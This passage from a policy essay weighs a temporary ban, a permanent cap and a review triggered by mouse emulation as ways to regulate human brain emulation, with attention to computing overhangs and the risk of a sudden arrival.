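A temporary ban could make human emulation arrive more suddenly. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg described the general worry in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If computers keep getting cheaper before developers learn how to build a digital mind, developers will be able to run a great many copies as soon as they do. AI researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. Peter Eckersley and Sandberg applied the idea to brains in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

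In the example of the ban, suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. A budget that would have run ten emulations in 2048 would run about 110 in 2055. The developers might also have everything else ready, because the cap lets them scan human brains and perfect their methods on mice. Within months of the ban's end, one company could be running a hundred copies of the same person before anyone had experience governing a single emulation. Without a ban, the first few emulations would have been expensive, and governments might have had several years to learn from them.

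One reply is that a lack of data, not computing, holds emulation back. Researchers can't scan a human brain suddenly if they first have to build thousands of microscopes. Building them would delay the first emulation after a ban, but it wouldn't do much to limit the number of copies, because once someone has scanned one brain, making another copy requires only more computers.

A second reply is that few people would build thousands of microscopes to scan brains they were forbidden to emulate. The overhang would then be smaller, but human emulation would take longer to arrive after the ban ended. A critic of the cap therefore can't count both the delay and the sudden arrival in full, because preparation during the ban shortens the delay but makes the arrival more sudden.

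Governments could also lift the ban in stages. They might allow a marmoset emulation first, then a few licensed human emulations, with limits on the number and speed of copies. If AI systems far more capable than people already existed by then, another hundred human-level minds might make little difference. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument is strongest if emulations would be among the most capable minds when the ban ended.

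### A permanent cap or a review?

A permanent cap would prevent the sudden arrival for as long as it lasted, but the direct loss would keep growing. If human emulation became possible in 2048, a permanent cap would have blocked it for 52 years by 2100, compared with seven years for the ban that ended in 2055. Funders who care only about human emulation would also have no reason to stay. But no legislature can stop a later one from repealing a law, so the overhang could still build up under a cap that everyone had thought was permanent.

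A ban with a fixed end date has a different weakness, which is that it could end too soon. The survey's median date for the first mouse emulation is 2065, so a ban that ended in 2055 would lapse before anyone had learned anything from one.

The alternative is to keep the cap until a mouse emulation exists and then review it. By then researchers would know much more about how much detail an emulation needs and how well its predictions hold up in living animals. They could also use that experience to estimate the cost of emulating a larger brain. Until someone can emulate a mouse, it is very unlikely that anyone could emulate a monkey, so waiting for the review would directly hold back almost no research. If Schons's optimistic dates are right, a review in the late 2030s would leave about a decade to decide before human emulation was possible.

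If advanced AI shortened that decade to a year, a slow review would itself delay research. If the review took three years and a marmoset emulation became possible after two, researchers would lose a year. Governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what the review would examine and starting it while the mouse emulation was still in progress.

They would also have to define success. If meeting the minimum standard for an emulation were enough to trigger the review, laboratories could claim success with a model that predicted very little about living mice. The field would first have to agree on a better trigger, such as a set of tests, repeatable by independent laboratories, of whether a model predicts what living mice will do when researchers silence particular cells.

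A review would also give any funder who wanted human emulation a reason to help pay for mouse emulation, because nothing else could reopen the question. People who favour the cap because they fear artificial suffering might see this as a drawback, because by the time of the review a billion-dollar mouse programme would have expensive equipment, trained staff and backers who expected to move on to primates, and the staff and backers would be pressing for the cap to go.
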